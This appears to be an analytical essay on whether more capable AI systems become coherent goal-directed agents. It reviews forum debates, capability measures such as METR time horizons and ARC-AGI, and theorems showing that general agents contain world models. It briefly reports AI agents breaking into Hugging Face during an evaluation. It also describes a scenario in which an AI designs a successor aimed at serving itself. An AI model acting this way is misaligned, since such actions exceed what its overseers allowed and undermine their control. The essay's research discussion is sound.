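This is a causal argument, and a delivery robot can show how it works. The robot earns a point if it delivers a parcel within 20 steps. The direct route takes 18 steps, and a pointless loop on the way adds three. A robot that loops needs 21 steps and earns nothing, so training makes looping less likely. If the limit were 30 steps, the looping robot would still earn its point, and training would not discourage the loop. The pressure that Yudkowsky describes exists wherever incoherence lowers the reward, so its effect depends on what developers choose to reward.

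Yudkowsky cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case where this had happened in practice. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. He thinks they succeeded because training had not left them with arbitrary preferences too incoherent for the job. The attack shows that agents can work effectively toward a result nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would rank their options consistently in other situations. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticizes explanations of the attack that rely on instrumental convergence, and suspects that the concept is too murkily defined to have predicted anything definite.

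One commenter answered Yudkowsky by dividing the argument into two parts. The first must show that outcomes are what matters to the system. The second shows that if they are, a highly competent system will seek resources and resist interference. According to this commenter, Shah's point is only that the second part depends on the first. A system that wanted to act at random and never plan ahead would not seek power, even if it became perfectly competent at satisfying that desire.

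The commenter thinks the first part can probably be supported, and accepts that training is one good reason to expect systems to care about outcomes. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct or the finished code runs. The commenter objects to leaving this step out. Without it, according to a defense of Shah's title in the same discussion, we could define coherence as effectively bringing about future outcomes and derive that coherent systems are goal-directed, but the derivation would be "partly trivial and circular".

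Others objected that this made "coherence arguments" too narrow a term, since people had long used it for a wide range of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's. The commenter who had divided the argument replied by restating Yudkowsky's comment as two claims:

- Developers will keep training systems on long tasks with verifiable rewards, which selects agents that are good at steering toward outcomes.
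- In the limit of high effectiveness, agents that are good at steering toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers.

The claim about developers is causal and could be false. The claim about the limit is nearly true by definition, because an agent that always brings about the outcome it ranks highest already acts like a maximizer. It becomes substantive if we apply it to real agents, which at best steer outcomes well but imperfectly.

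The participants also argued about a school class that runs a pretend stock market. The students don't care about play money, but they love making the price display show a funny number such as 666. The commenter who had restated Yudkowsky's argument used the class to show that the usual coherence results fail when people don't care about the outcome in question. There would be easy profits everywhere, and nobody would take them. The reply was that these students would soon run out of play money, and whoever traded consistently would then set the prices.

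That reply identifies a cause, selection by losses, but it is about the market rather than the students. The prices may become coherent while the students who made them funny lose their money but otherwise stay the same. The reply also requires at least one trader who wants to profit. If all the students only want funny numbers, there will be nobody to take over.

Shah's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than the title of his post suggests. In later comments he wrote that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions and empirical claims that theorems can't replace, but he didn't call the arguments wrong. When he wrote the post, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, would lead to very powerful AI. He later came to think this was more likely, and so also thought it more likely that powerful systems would be goal-directed, but he didn't change his mind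 about the theorems.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists three arguments that could supply the missing step. In the training argument, rewards for results produce systems that care about results. In the external competition argument, systems that care only about results outcompete those with other concerns. In the internal competition argument, desires about the future win out over other desires within a single system. Byrnes considers all three right about the direction of the effect. Each describes a process that could turn out to be weak, so none is true by definition. For instance, training might reward following instructions as well as getting results, and customers might refuse to buy a ruthless system however effective it was.

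### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

The forum writer 1a3orn doubts that making systems capable will make them coherent. 1a3orn uses "coherent" to mean, roughly, having no conflicting drives and acting for the same purposes at all times. People who want to get more done earn money, befriend the powerful and take courses, while people who want to become more coherent do other things, such as going on a long walk to think about what they have really wanted over the years. Some people devote their whole lives to inner consistency and accomplish little else.

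1a3orn admits that the analogy proves nothing by itself, but gives two reasons to take it seriously. First, capability is mostly knowledge of the world, whereas coherence requires an agent to know and change itself, and an agent with limited computing power has to divide that power between the two. Second, humans and language models learn to act long before they can reflect, so both end up with a tangle of habits, triggered by different situations, that they can't easily inspect or untangle.

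One commenter replied that a superintelligence that was a "hot mess" would not be very useful, and so would not really be superintelligent, because coherent goals are almost part of what the word means. On that definition, no counterexample could refute the convergence claim, so the claim no longer predicts anything. If developers built an incoherent machine that outperformed people at every task, the commenter would have to deny that it was superintelligent, but it would be just as powerful.

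Another reply defined coherence as not choosing an option that gets you less of everything you want than another available option would. Most effective people are probably coherent in this sense most of the time, even if they want many different things. This doesn't contradict 1a3orn, who was talking about people with a single consistent purpose. The taxi passenger fails both tests. A doctor who also wants to be a musician, and divides the week sensibly between the hospital and the orchestra, passes the commenter's test but may fail 1a3orn's.

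A more informative reply held that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from minds themselves. A process that carries out a long project has to direct thousands of actions toward the same end, and it will fail if its aim changes every few minutes. So as developers aim for longer tasks, they will select processes that stay on course. This reply gives a cause for coherence, but it also raises the question of whether success at long tasks is already a measure of coherence. 1a3orn largely agreed, but distinguished the process from the mind inside it. A language model could pursue one aim consistently throughout a project and a different aim in the next, with no overall purpose in its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. That would matter for safety, since many accounts of the danger assume that the model has a goal of its own that lasts from one conversation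 to the next.

The same commenter argued that minds nevertheless tend toward coherence from within. Drives concerned with the distant future have more influence on a mind's long-term behavior, because its other drives aren't directed at that behavior. The long-term drives will therefore come to control the others, and conflicts among the long-term drives will be resolved. 1a3orn replied that data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its present drives do. An environment may reward only short-term results, or may reward people for being predictable and following simple rules. Long-term drives would then have no advantage. Both sides are making claims about causes, and experiments could show which causes are stronger.

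Another participant, who studies whether models can keep secrets, proposed a test that separates different kinds of coherence. Suppose developers train a model to deny that it knows who won the 2024 US elections, and other people then try to get the answer out of it. A fully coherent liar would never slip. The researcher expected the secret would not be hard to extract, and saw no reason for smarter models to be much better at keeping it. To be economically valuable, a system would have to pursue a goal for a long time and resist strangers who try to trick it into, say, emptying its bank account, but it would not have to keep up a lie under every kind of questioning. Developers could therefore have strong reasons to make systems that reliably pursue goals without ever making one that lies with full coherence.

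A capable system that lacks coherence might also build a successor that has it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and can't work out which of them are its real goals. It puts the question off and designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Coherence could arise this way even if training never removed circular preferences, but only if a system unsure of its own goals preferred a successor with one fixed purpose and could reliably give it that purpose, which human developers have not yet learned to do.

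## Measures of capability that do not mention an ideal agent

Training and competition might make capable systems coherent, but nobody can test this with a measure that already counts coherence as part of capability. Biologists and psychologists faced the same problem long before AI researchers did, and how they dealt with it suggests what a better measure would need.

### Fitness and test scores

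"The fittest survive" is meant to explain why some organisms leave more descendants than others. If "fittest" only means "those that left the most descendants", the sentence is true whatever happens and explains nothing. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this complaint in 1979 by treating fitness as a propensity, the number of offspring we should expect an organism to have given its physical traits and surroundings. Fragility is also a propensity, because a wine glass is fragile due to its material and shape even if nobody ever drops it.

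On this definition, fitness and survival don't always go together. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other goes on to have five children. The twins had the same traits and lived in the same place, so they were equally fit and one was lucky, although counting descendants would make the survivor fitter. A biologist can also estimate fitness in advance. If birds hunt moths by sight on dark trees, dark moths should leave more offspring than pale ones, but next year's count may show otherwise. Philosophers still argue over whether this rescues the slogan, and some think Darwin's theory never needed it. Either way, a claim about which traits help which organisms has content that the slogan lacks.

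Psychologists had their own version of the problem. In 1923, Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He admitted that this definition was narrow and offered it only as a starting point. Taken alone, it could not be wrong, but Boring also reported that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on another, and that children roughly keep their rank as they grow up. The definition does not guarantee either result. If people who were good at arithmetic had been bad at seeing how words relate, there would have been no reason to speak of one intelligence.

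Boring attributed the correlations between tests to a "common factor", which each test involved along with some special ability. He accepted exceptions, such as competent army surgeons who scored low. He also refused to count an animal's performance in a maze as a test of intelligence until someone showed that it correlated with other tests.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, objects that it is circular to infer a capacity from a behavior and then use the capacity to explain the behavior. He compares this to Molière's joke that a sleeping potion works because of its "dormitive principle". Critics of the common factor similarly object that the only evidence for it is the correlations it is supposed to explain. This is a good objection to explanations, since "she scored well because she is intelligent" adds little if her scores are all we know about her. But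 a test of the convergence claim needs only a forecast, such as predicting her result on an eleventh test from her results on ten. That forecast can fail whether or not the common factor corresponds to anything in her head.

### Four requirements

These two cases, together with the trouble that Υ and its rivals ran into, suggest four requirements for a measure of capability that could put the convergence claim to the test:

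1. The score comes from the system's behavior.
2. Nobody has to attribute a utility function to the system to calculate the score.
3. The score could rise while coherence falls.
4. The score predicts performance on new tasks.

A marking scheme defines success on a task without implying that the system has that goal. For example, a student who loves algebra and one who wants to please a parent can get the same mark. One possible example is enough to show that a system's score could rise while its coherence falls, and experiments can then measure how often this happens. If a score predicted nothing, it would only record past results, like a count of descendants.

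### How long a task a system can finish

The most widely cited measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, which is usually much longer than the AI spends on it.

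Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets the number. Its suite contained 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that checks the result. METR typically had about four software engineers attempt a task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI system on each task several times and fitted a curve:

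log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how strong the system is, and β is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a system has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and it has about a 23% chance of completing a 256-minute task. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes. Nothing in the calculation refers to an ideal agent or to what the system wants.

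The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading systems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

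In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

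The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a system's horizon by a factor of 2.3. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. That would be a serious problem for judging whether progress is speeding up, but it matters less for the convergence claim, which we can test using only the systems' ranking.

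Within software, a time horizon predicts performance on new tasks well. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a larger suite, the new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But even within software, the time a task takes people leaves much of the variation in AI performance unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

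The predictions get worse outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time hardly correlates with AI success at understanding videos, and another group's similar result for a broad range of economically useful work. Ordinary office conditions may matter as much as the subject. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's trend to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. He compared this with horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, based on what OpenAI and Google had reported about AI on their own staff's work. The comparison is rough, since the 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

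### One ability score from many tests

A second approach does without human times and estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task together. The method is item response theory, which designers of school examinations use to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

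log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A system with ability 1 solves a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a task of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. For a system with ability 2, the figures are 88% and 27%. The stronger system must have a higher success rate on every task. If the weaker system did better on the hard tasks, no choice of abilities and difficulties would fit, so a good fit is a discovery of the same kind as Boring's correlations.

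The best-known score of this type is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside unit such as human time, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret. When they computed Rasch-type abilities from METR's data and rescaled them, the results nearly matched METR's time horizons. The two methods seem to measure much the same thing, at least in software.

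But one number does not capture everything about a system. If outcomes depended only on ability and task length, all of a system's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Systems evidently have particular strengths and weaknesses that an overall score does not show. These also matter at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

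### Learning from little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it with practice. If one system solves 80 puzzles out of 100 after seeing three examples of each kind, and another needs a million, their scores are equal but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet proposed measuring that efficiency. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

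intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)],

where generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system practiced, priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received in training. The exact version defines these by the lengths of programs, including the shortest program that solves the task. It therefore contains an ideal solution to each task, but no ideal agent with preferences. Like Υ, it is uncomputable.

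The practical counterpart to Chollet's definition is a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the original, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so a laboratory can raise it by training the system on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet's definition would count that training against the system. OpenAI's o3 solved most of the original puzzles in late 2024. A harder set followed in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. It compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.

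This measure is meant to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, so it meets that requirement by design if the puzzles are representative. A system could also be capable by this measure without being fully coherent. For example, it could infer the rule of every new game within a few moves and still have circular preferences about which game to play next. But counting actions penalizes a player who walks in circles during a game, so the score partly depends on coherence.

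### People as the yardstick

Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) compare machines with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides human abilities into ten groups, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed levels that run from about the ability of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to above every human. Narrow and general systems are rated separately, so AlphaGo can reach a high level at one game without being an AGI. The team chose to rate what systems can do, not how they do it.

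Shane Legg, who devised Υ with Hutter, now also uses a standard of this kind. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. This definition does not mention AIXI, and a system could meet it while remaining very far from AIXI.

A system can match human performance without being coherent, because people are not coherent. Most people make a pair of choices between $1 million and $5 million gambles that no utility function fits. A system that equaled human performance on every item of Hendrycks's list could make the same choices. Its score could even rise as it became less consistent, unless the tests measured consistency.

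These measures are weakest at predicting abilities they don't test. Among people, someone who can do university mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from last week, so we can learn something about one ability by testing the other. GPT-5 was strong in mathematics but scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. Boring would not accept the maze as an intelligence test without evidence of a correlation, and tests of machines call for the same caution. The correlations that give human test scores their meaning come from studies of humans, so researchers have to establish them separately for machines.

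### Size and prediction error

Researchers who want a measure that doesn't involve coherence sometimes use a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, or adjustable values. Size doesn't meet the requirement that a score come from behavior. A network with a trillion random parameters is as large as a trained network with a trillion parameters, but it produces gibberish. Larger models usually perform better within a family that one developer trained in the same way, so size can stand in for capability there, but it is little use for comparing different developers' systems.

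Training loss does come from behavior. For a language model, it is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each next piece of text. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a model that always predicts heads with probability 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per toss. One that predicts 0.8 has an average loss of 0.72 bits, which is the lowest any forecast can achieve. So this scale, too, has an ideal at one end, and as a model's loss falls, it comes closer by definition to the score of an ideal predictor. But an ideal predictor need not have preferences.

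Better prediction can even make a model's choices less coherent. Suppose models learn from the records of shoppers who choose apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples. A poor model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance. A good one predicts the shoppers' circular choices, so it has a lower loss. If a developer then uses the models to choose fruit by continuing the record, the good model's choices will be circular more reliably than the poor one's. Loss can also miss gains in capability, because developers now improve their models a great deal after the initial training on text, often by rewarding correct answers. This can make a model much better at tasks without making it any better at predicting text.

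None of these measures requires anyone to attribute a utility function to the system. They differ on the other three requirements.

| Measure | Comes from behavior? | Where it predicts best | Could it rise while coherence falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes | Software tasks with automatic checks | Across tasks, yes; within a task, hardly |
| Ability fitted across benchmarks | Yes | Tests like those in the index | Yes, unless the benchmarks test consistency |
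| Learning efficiency | Partly; it also needs an estimate of prior knowledge | Unfamiliar puzzles and games | Yes, though wasted moves can lower the score |
| Comparison with people | Yes | Abilities that the tests cover | Yes, since people are inconsistent too |
| Model size | No | Models from one family | Yes |
| Training loss | Yes | Text like the training text | Yes, if the text is inconsistent |

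### Whether long tasks already measure coherence

The time horizon is the obvious choice for testing the convergence claim because it covers the kind of work that developers are racing to automate, but long tasks also require persistence, as one reply to 1a3orn pointed out. If a time horizon already measures coherence, finding that systems with longer horizons are more coherent tells us nothing new.

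METR's choice of tasks makes the objection stronger, because a system that loses track of what it is doing will fail at them. Each task has to be a coherent unit that people cannot easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical example of a task that qualifies is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

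The effect could be large. If a system has all the knowledge it needs, fails only by wandering off course, and has a 90% chance of staying on course through each hour's worth of human work, it will finish a 6.6-hour task half the time. If that chance rises to 99%, its horizon, the length of task it finishes half the time, rises to 69 hours. This tenfold increase comes entirely from steadiness. A researcher who then reported that the system with the longer horizon was also better at sticking to its task would have measured the same thing twice.

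Real horizons also depend on other things. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies METR's idea to systems that have to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. On 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and these horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019. Giving a single answer requires little persistence, so this growth must come mostly from knowledge and quick inference. Some of the growth in ordinary time horizons probably has the same source, but we can't tell how much from the horizon alone.

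A system can also be steady within a task without being fully coherent. The instructions supply the aim, so the system only has to keep working toward it. Like the job seeker who could not choose between Oslo and Lisbon, it need not rank every pair of options. Pointless detours lower its score only if they use up the time or computing budget that METR allows.

METR's formula does not include coherence across tasks. Its inputs are the human times and a table of which attempts succeeded. Each attempt starts afresh, and the calculation never compares a choice in one task with a choice in another. Two systems with the same table have the same horizon, even if one would make the same choices under any wording and the other would contradict itself from one request to the next.

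### The clinic's reminders

Suppose a software company has an AI system that can finish projects that would take a person a day. Whenever a client leaves open how to remind customers of their appointments, the system chooses text messages. The company replaces it with a new version that can finish projects that would take a person a working week. A clinic asks the new version for a booking website and lets it decide whether to send reminders by text or email. The new version chooses texts and keeps track of that decision through the project's thousands of steps, and the site passes every check.

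Another clinic orders the same site, but its request says "by email or by text". This time the system chooses email, because it always prefers whichever option the request names first, and again carries out the plan perfectly. Both sites work, so both count as successes. The system's horizon has risen from about 8 hours to about 40, but its preferences are less consistent than its predecessor's.

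The inconsistency can cost money. Suppose the first clinic lets the system manage its reminders, and a supplier charges $500 to change from one kind to the other. Every month the manager asks which would be better, naming the two options in the opposite order from the month before, and the system switches. After ten changes the clinic has paid $5,000 and its reminders go out as they did at the start, though the system has completed ten more tasks without an error.

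As with the two shopping trips, we have to assume something about what preferences can depend on before any behavior counts as inconsistent. Otherwise, the system could be called coherent because it values whatever comes first in a sentence. Here we assume that the clinic cares how its patients get their reminders and does not care about word order. A researcher who tests for coherence by rewording requests has to make and defend an assumption of this kind.

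A better reply is that real clients reword their requests in the middle of a project. If the clinic's manager sent an email every morning and the system rebuilt the reminders each time, it might never finish the site. That is true, so how much coherence a time horizon requires depends on the tasks. METR's software tasks were self-contained and came with full instructions, so they hardly tested whether a system responds consistently to reworded requests. A task such as running the clinic's office for a year would include dozens of reworded questions, and a strict examiner would deduct the wasted $5,000. Longer and more open-ended suites, like the one METR introduced in November 2026, may require more coherence than the old one, and researchers comparing horizons from the two suites should check for this. But even a year-long task would not compare the system's choices for one clinic with its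 choices for another.

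## Theorems that run from performance to inner structure

A system's time horizon can rise while its choices become less consistent from one task to the next, so a task score alone does not establish coherence. But a good score might still require a certain inner structure, and a theorem could prove that it does. Such a theorem is not circular if its premise is about performance and its conclusion is about something the premise does not mention. An example is "Any policy that does well on these tasks contains accurate information about its environment." The claim "Any policy with a nearly maximal Υ has low regret" does not qualify, because its premise and conclusion describe the same score.

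The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, but the fixed response can be the same for every state. For example, in a hut where it is always freezing, the best regulator may be a heater that never turns off, which contains no information about the weather.

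### Good decisions after a change

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about agents that cope with change. Their agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the state of the environment. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, and a causal model records which influence which, and with what probabilities. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when a doctor cures a disease.

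The premise is that the agent's expected utility stays within δ of the best possible after any intervention from a large set, when the agent knows which intervention took place. The set includes every way of resetting variables without regard to the values of the others, and every random mixture of these. The agent's decisions and utility function then determine the causal model of everything that bears on its utility. The recovered model is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak influences but never includes a false one.

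The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. In an example adapted from the paper, nobody can observe diseases X and Y directly, but doctors can cure them. A doctor must decide whether to give everyone on a ward a painkiller. Among patients without X, it is worth 3 points to those who have Y and costs 1 point to those who don't. We mix two groups of patients, one cured of X only and the other cured of both diseases. The doctor knows the proportions but cannot tell the groups apart. Suppose the doctor stops giving the painkiller when the first group falls below 62.5% of the ward. At that point the gain in one group must equal the loss in the other:

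0.625 × [3p − (1 − p)] = 0.375 × 1,

where p is the share of the first group that has Y. This gives p = 0.4, although nobody asked the doctor how common Y was. If the same method gives 0.7 for patients who all have X, then X makes Y more likely. Varying Y instead would show whether Y also affects X.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require a precise coincidence, such as a variable that affects the spread of outcomes but never their average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the same variables. An agent that learned to cope with change while pursuing one goal would therefore have the information needed to pursue quite different ones.

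The recovery method was tested on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. The agent was simulated rather than trained, and it chose at random whenever the worse decision was still within the regret bound. When that bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the method works, but not that trained systems satisfy the premise.

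The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. This assumption is a better fit for a program that labels X-rays than for a robot that moves furniture. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

### Success at many goals

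In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). They define a world model as an approximation of all these transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

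The premise is that for every goal of depth n or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P(success),

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational or has consistent preferences. They prove that its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

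If P is 0.3 and δ is 10%, the estimate is within about 0.07 for goals of depth 101, and within 0.007 for depth 10,001. At depth 10,001, even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have the probability right to within about 0.02.

A robot and a faulty door illustrate the proof. The door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then get at most k openings in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then get more than k. It cannot affect how often the door opens, so its chance of success depends only on which arm it raises. There is a 38% chance of at most two openings and a 65% chance of at most three. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when k is 2 and its left arm when k is 3, and this switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3 for the door's chance of opening. If δ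 is 50%, the robot need only reach half the best possible success rate. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4, a range that narrows with more pushes.

The result depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it can reach with its next action, its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If every action has the same effect, it doesn't even need to know which is most likely to work.

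They tested the recovery of world models in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained each agent on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then queried it with goals of increasing depth. The average error fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and the shallowest goals, to 0.031. More experience reduced the error more than deeper goals did. For agents trained on 500 steps, the deepest goals reduced it only to 0.155, presumably because more precise queries can't recover knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

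Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the premise, so the results suggest that good average performance may be enough. But these agents already contained an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The method used only their choices, so recovering the model tested the method, but it did not test whether agents built without such a model acquire one.

The two theorems recover different knowledge. If smoke and an alarm always appear in the same time step, transition probabilities do not reveal which causes the other. An agent that only receives new goals may never need to know, but an agent that has to cope with someone disabling the alarm does need to. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

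### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 proof requires an agent that never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements if δ is below 50%. The proof cannot work above that limit because an agent that chose an arm by tossing a coin would reach at least half the best possible success rate in the door game while revealing nothing about the door.

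Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences, but a choice between two sequences can be just as informative. If a perfect robot would choose one opening over four failures in a row as its goal, but three failures in a row over one opening, the probability of an opening must lie between 0.276 and 0.318.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the maximum failure rate with an average over tasks, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. With this change, the bound on the agent's average error no longer shrinks to zero as goals get deeper. If the average failure rate is 5%, the bound stays at 0.05 or more at any depth, because the agent may have learned nothing about a few of the transitions. Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment must have a memory that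 distinguishes histories calling for different predictions. Under further assumptions, any two agents whose regret approaches zero must draw the same distinctions between situations, though they may encode them differently. This is a form of structural convergence, but it applies to the distinctions agents can make and not to their preferences.

Even a perfect agent cannot know some things. Suppose half of all patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. An agent can choose the best treatment without knowing which is true. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened under a different choice.

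A theorem in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an agent's failures can also reveal errors in its world model, provided it plans nearly optimally by that model. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate V by more than a fraction γ on goals of depth n, but by at most δ according to its own model, then the model's error per step must exceed (γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n). For instance, if V is 90%, γ is 50%, δ is 10% and n is 10, the error must be more than about 0.019. Without the assumption about planning, we could not tell whether the agent failed because its model was wrong or because it used a good model badly.

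### Whether the circle returns

All these premises compare an agent with an optimal policy, so they still use an ideal agent, but only as a standard for the score. The conclusion is about information, which is not part of the definition of a failure rate. No system can be a counterexample to a valid theorem, but this theorem needs a proof because it doesn't follow from the meanings of the words alone. The conclusion also fails if we restrict the goals to a single step. We can check the theorem's prediction for a particular machine by recovering the model from the machine's choices and comparing it with the environment.

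The choice of tasks introduces a subtler kind of circularity. Cifuentes observes that an agent can perform optimally on the goals in the proof by moving mostly at random after its first move. The only skill it needs is working out which alternative is more probable. The goals in effect test knowledge of the environment's probabilities, so it is less surprising that an agent that achieves them must contain that knowledge. Cifuentes adds that moving at random is optimal only because the agent has unlimited time, and that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

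It also matters whether the goals refer to the environment's true states or only to what the agent observes. In an environment where every state looks the same, the theorem still applies to goals about the true states, but the agent may achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Nayebi concludes more generally that an agent's performance guarantees only the internal structure that its tasks test.

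This weakens the case for applying the theorems to ordinary work. The maintenance robot's choice between repairing the machine and fetching an engineer shows which has the better chance of success, but only a long series of closely matched choices would show how large that chance is. Many useful jobs may involve few such choices, in which case a system could do them well with a much rougher model.

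Researchers can also reason in a circle when they look for a model inside a network. A common test is to alter the part that seems to represent the world and check whether the system's behavior adapts as it should. Richens and colleagues warn that, by the 2024 theorem, assuming good behavior under such interventions is close to assuming a causal model from the start. Their own method needs only the agent's choices.

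### A model without a goal

The theorems show that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A large enough lookup table of good choices would satisfy their premise and would also encode the model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior does not require explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. The 2025 theorem shows that general agents must learn how their environment works, but not whether they represent this knowledge explicitly.

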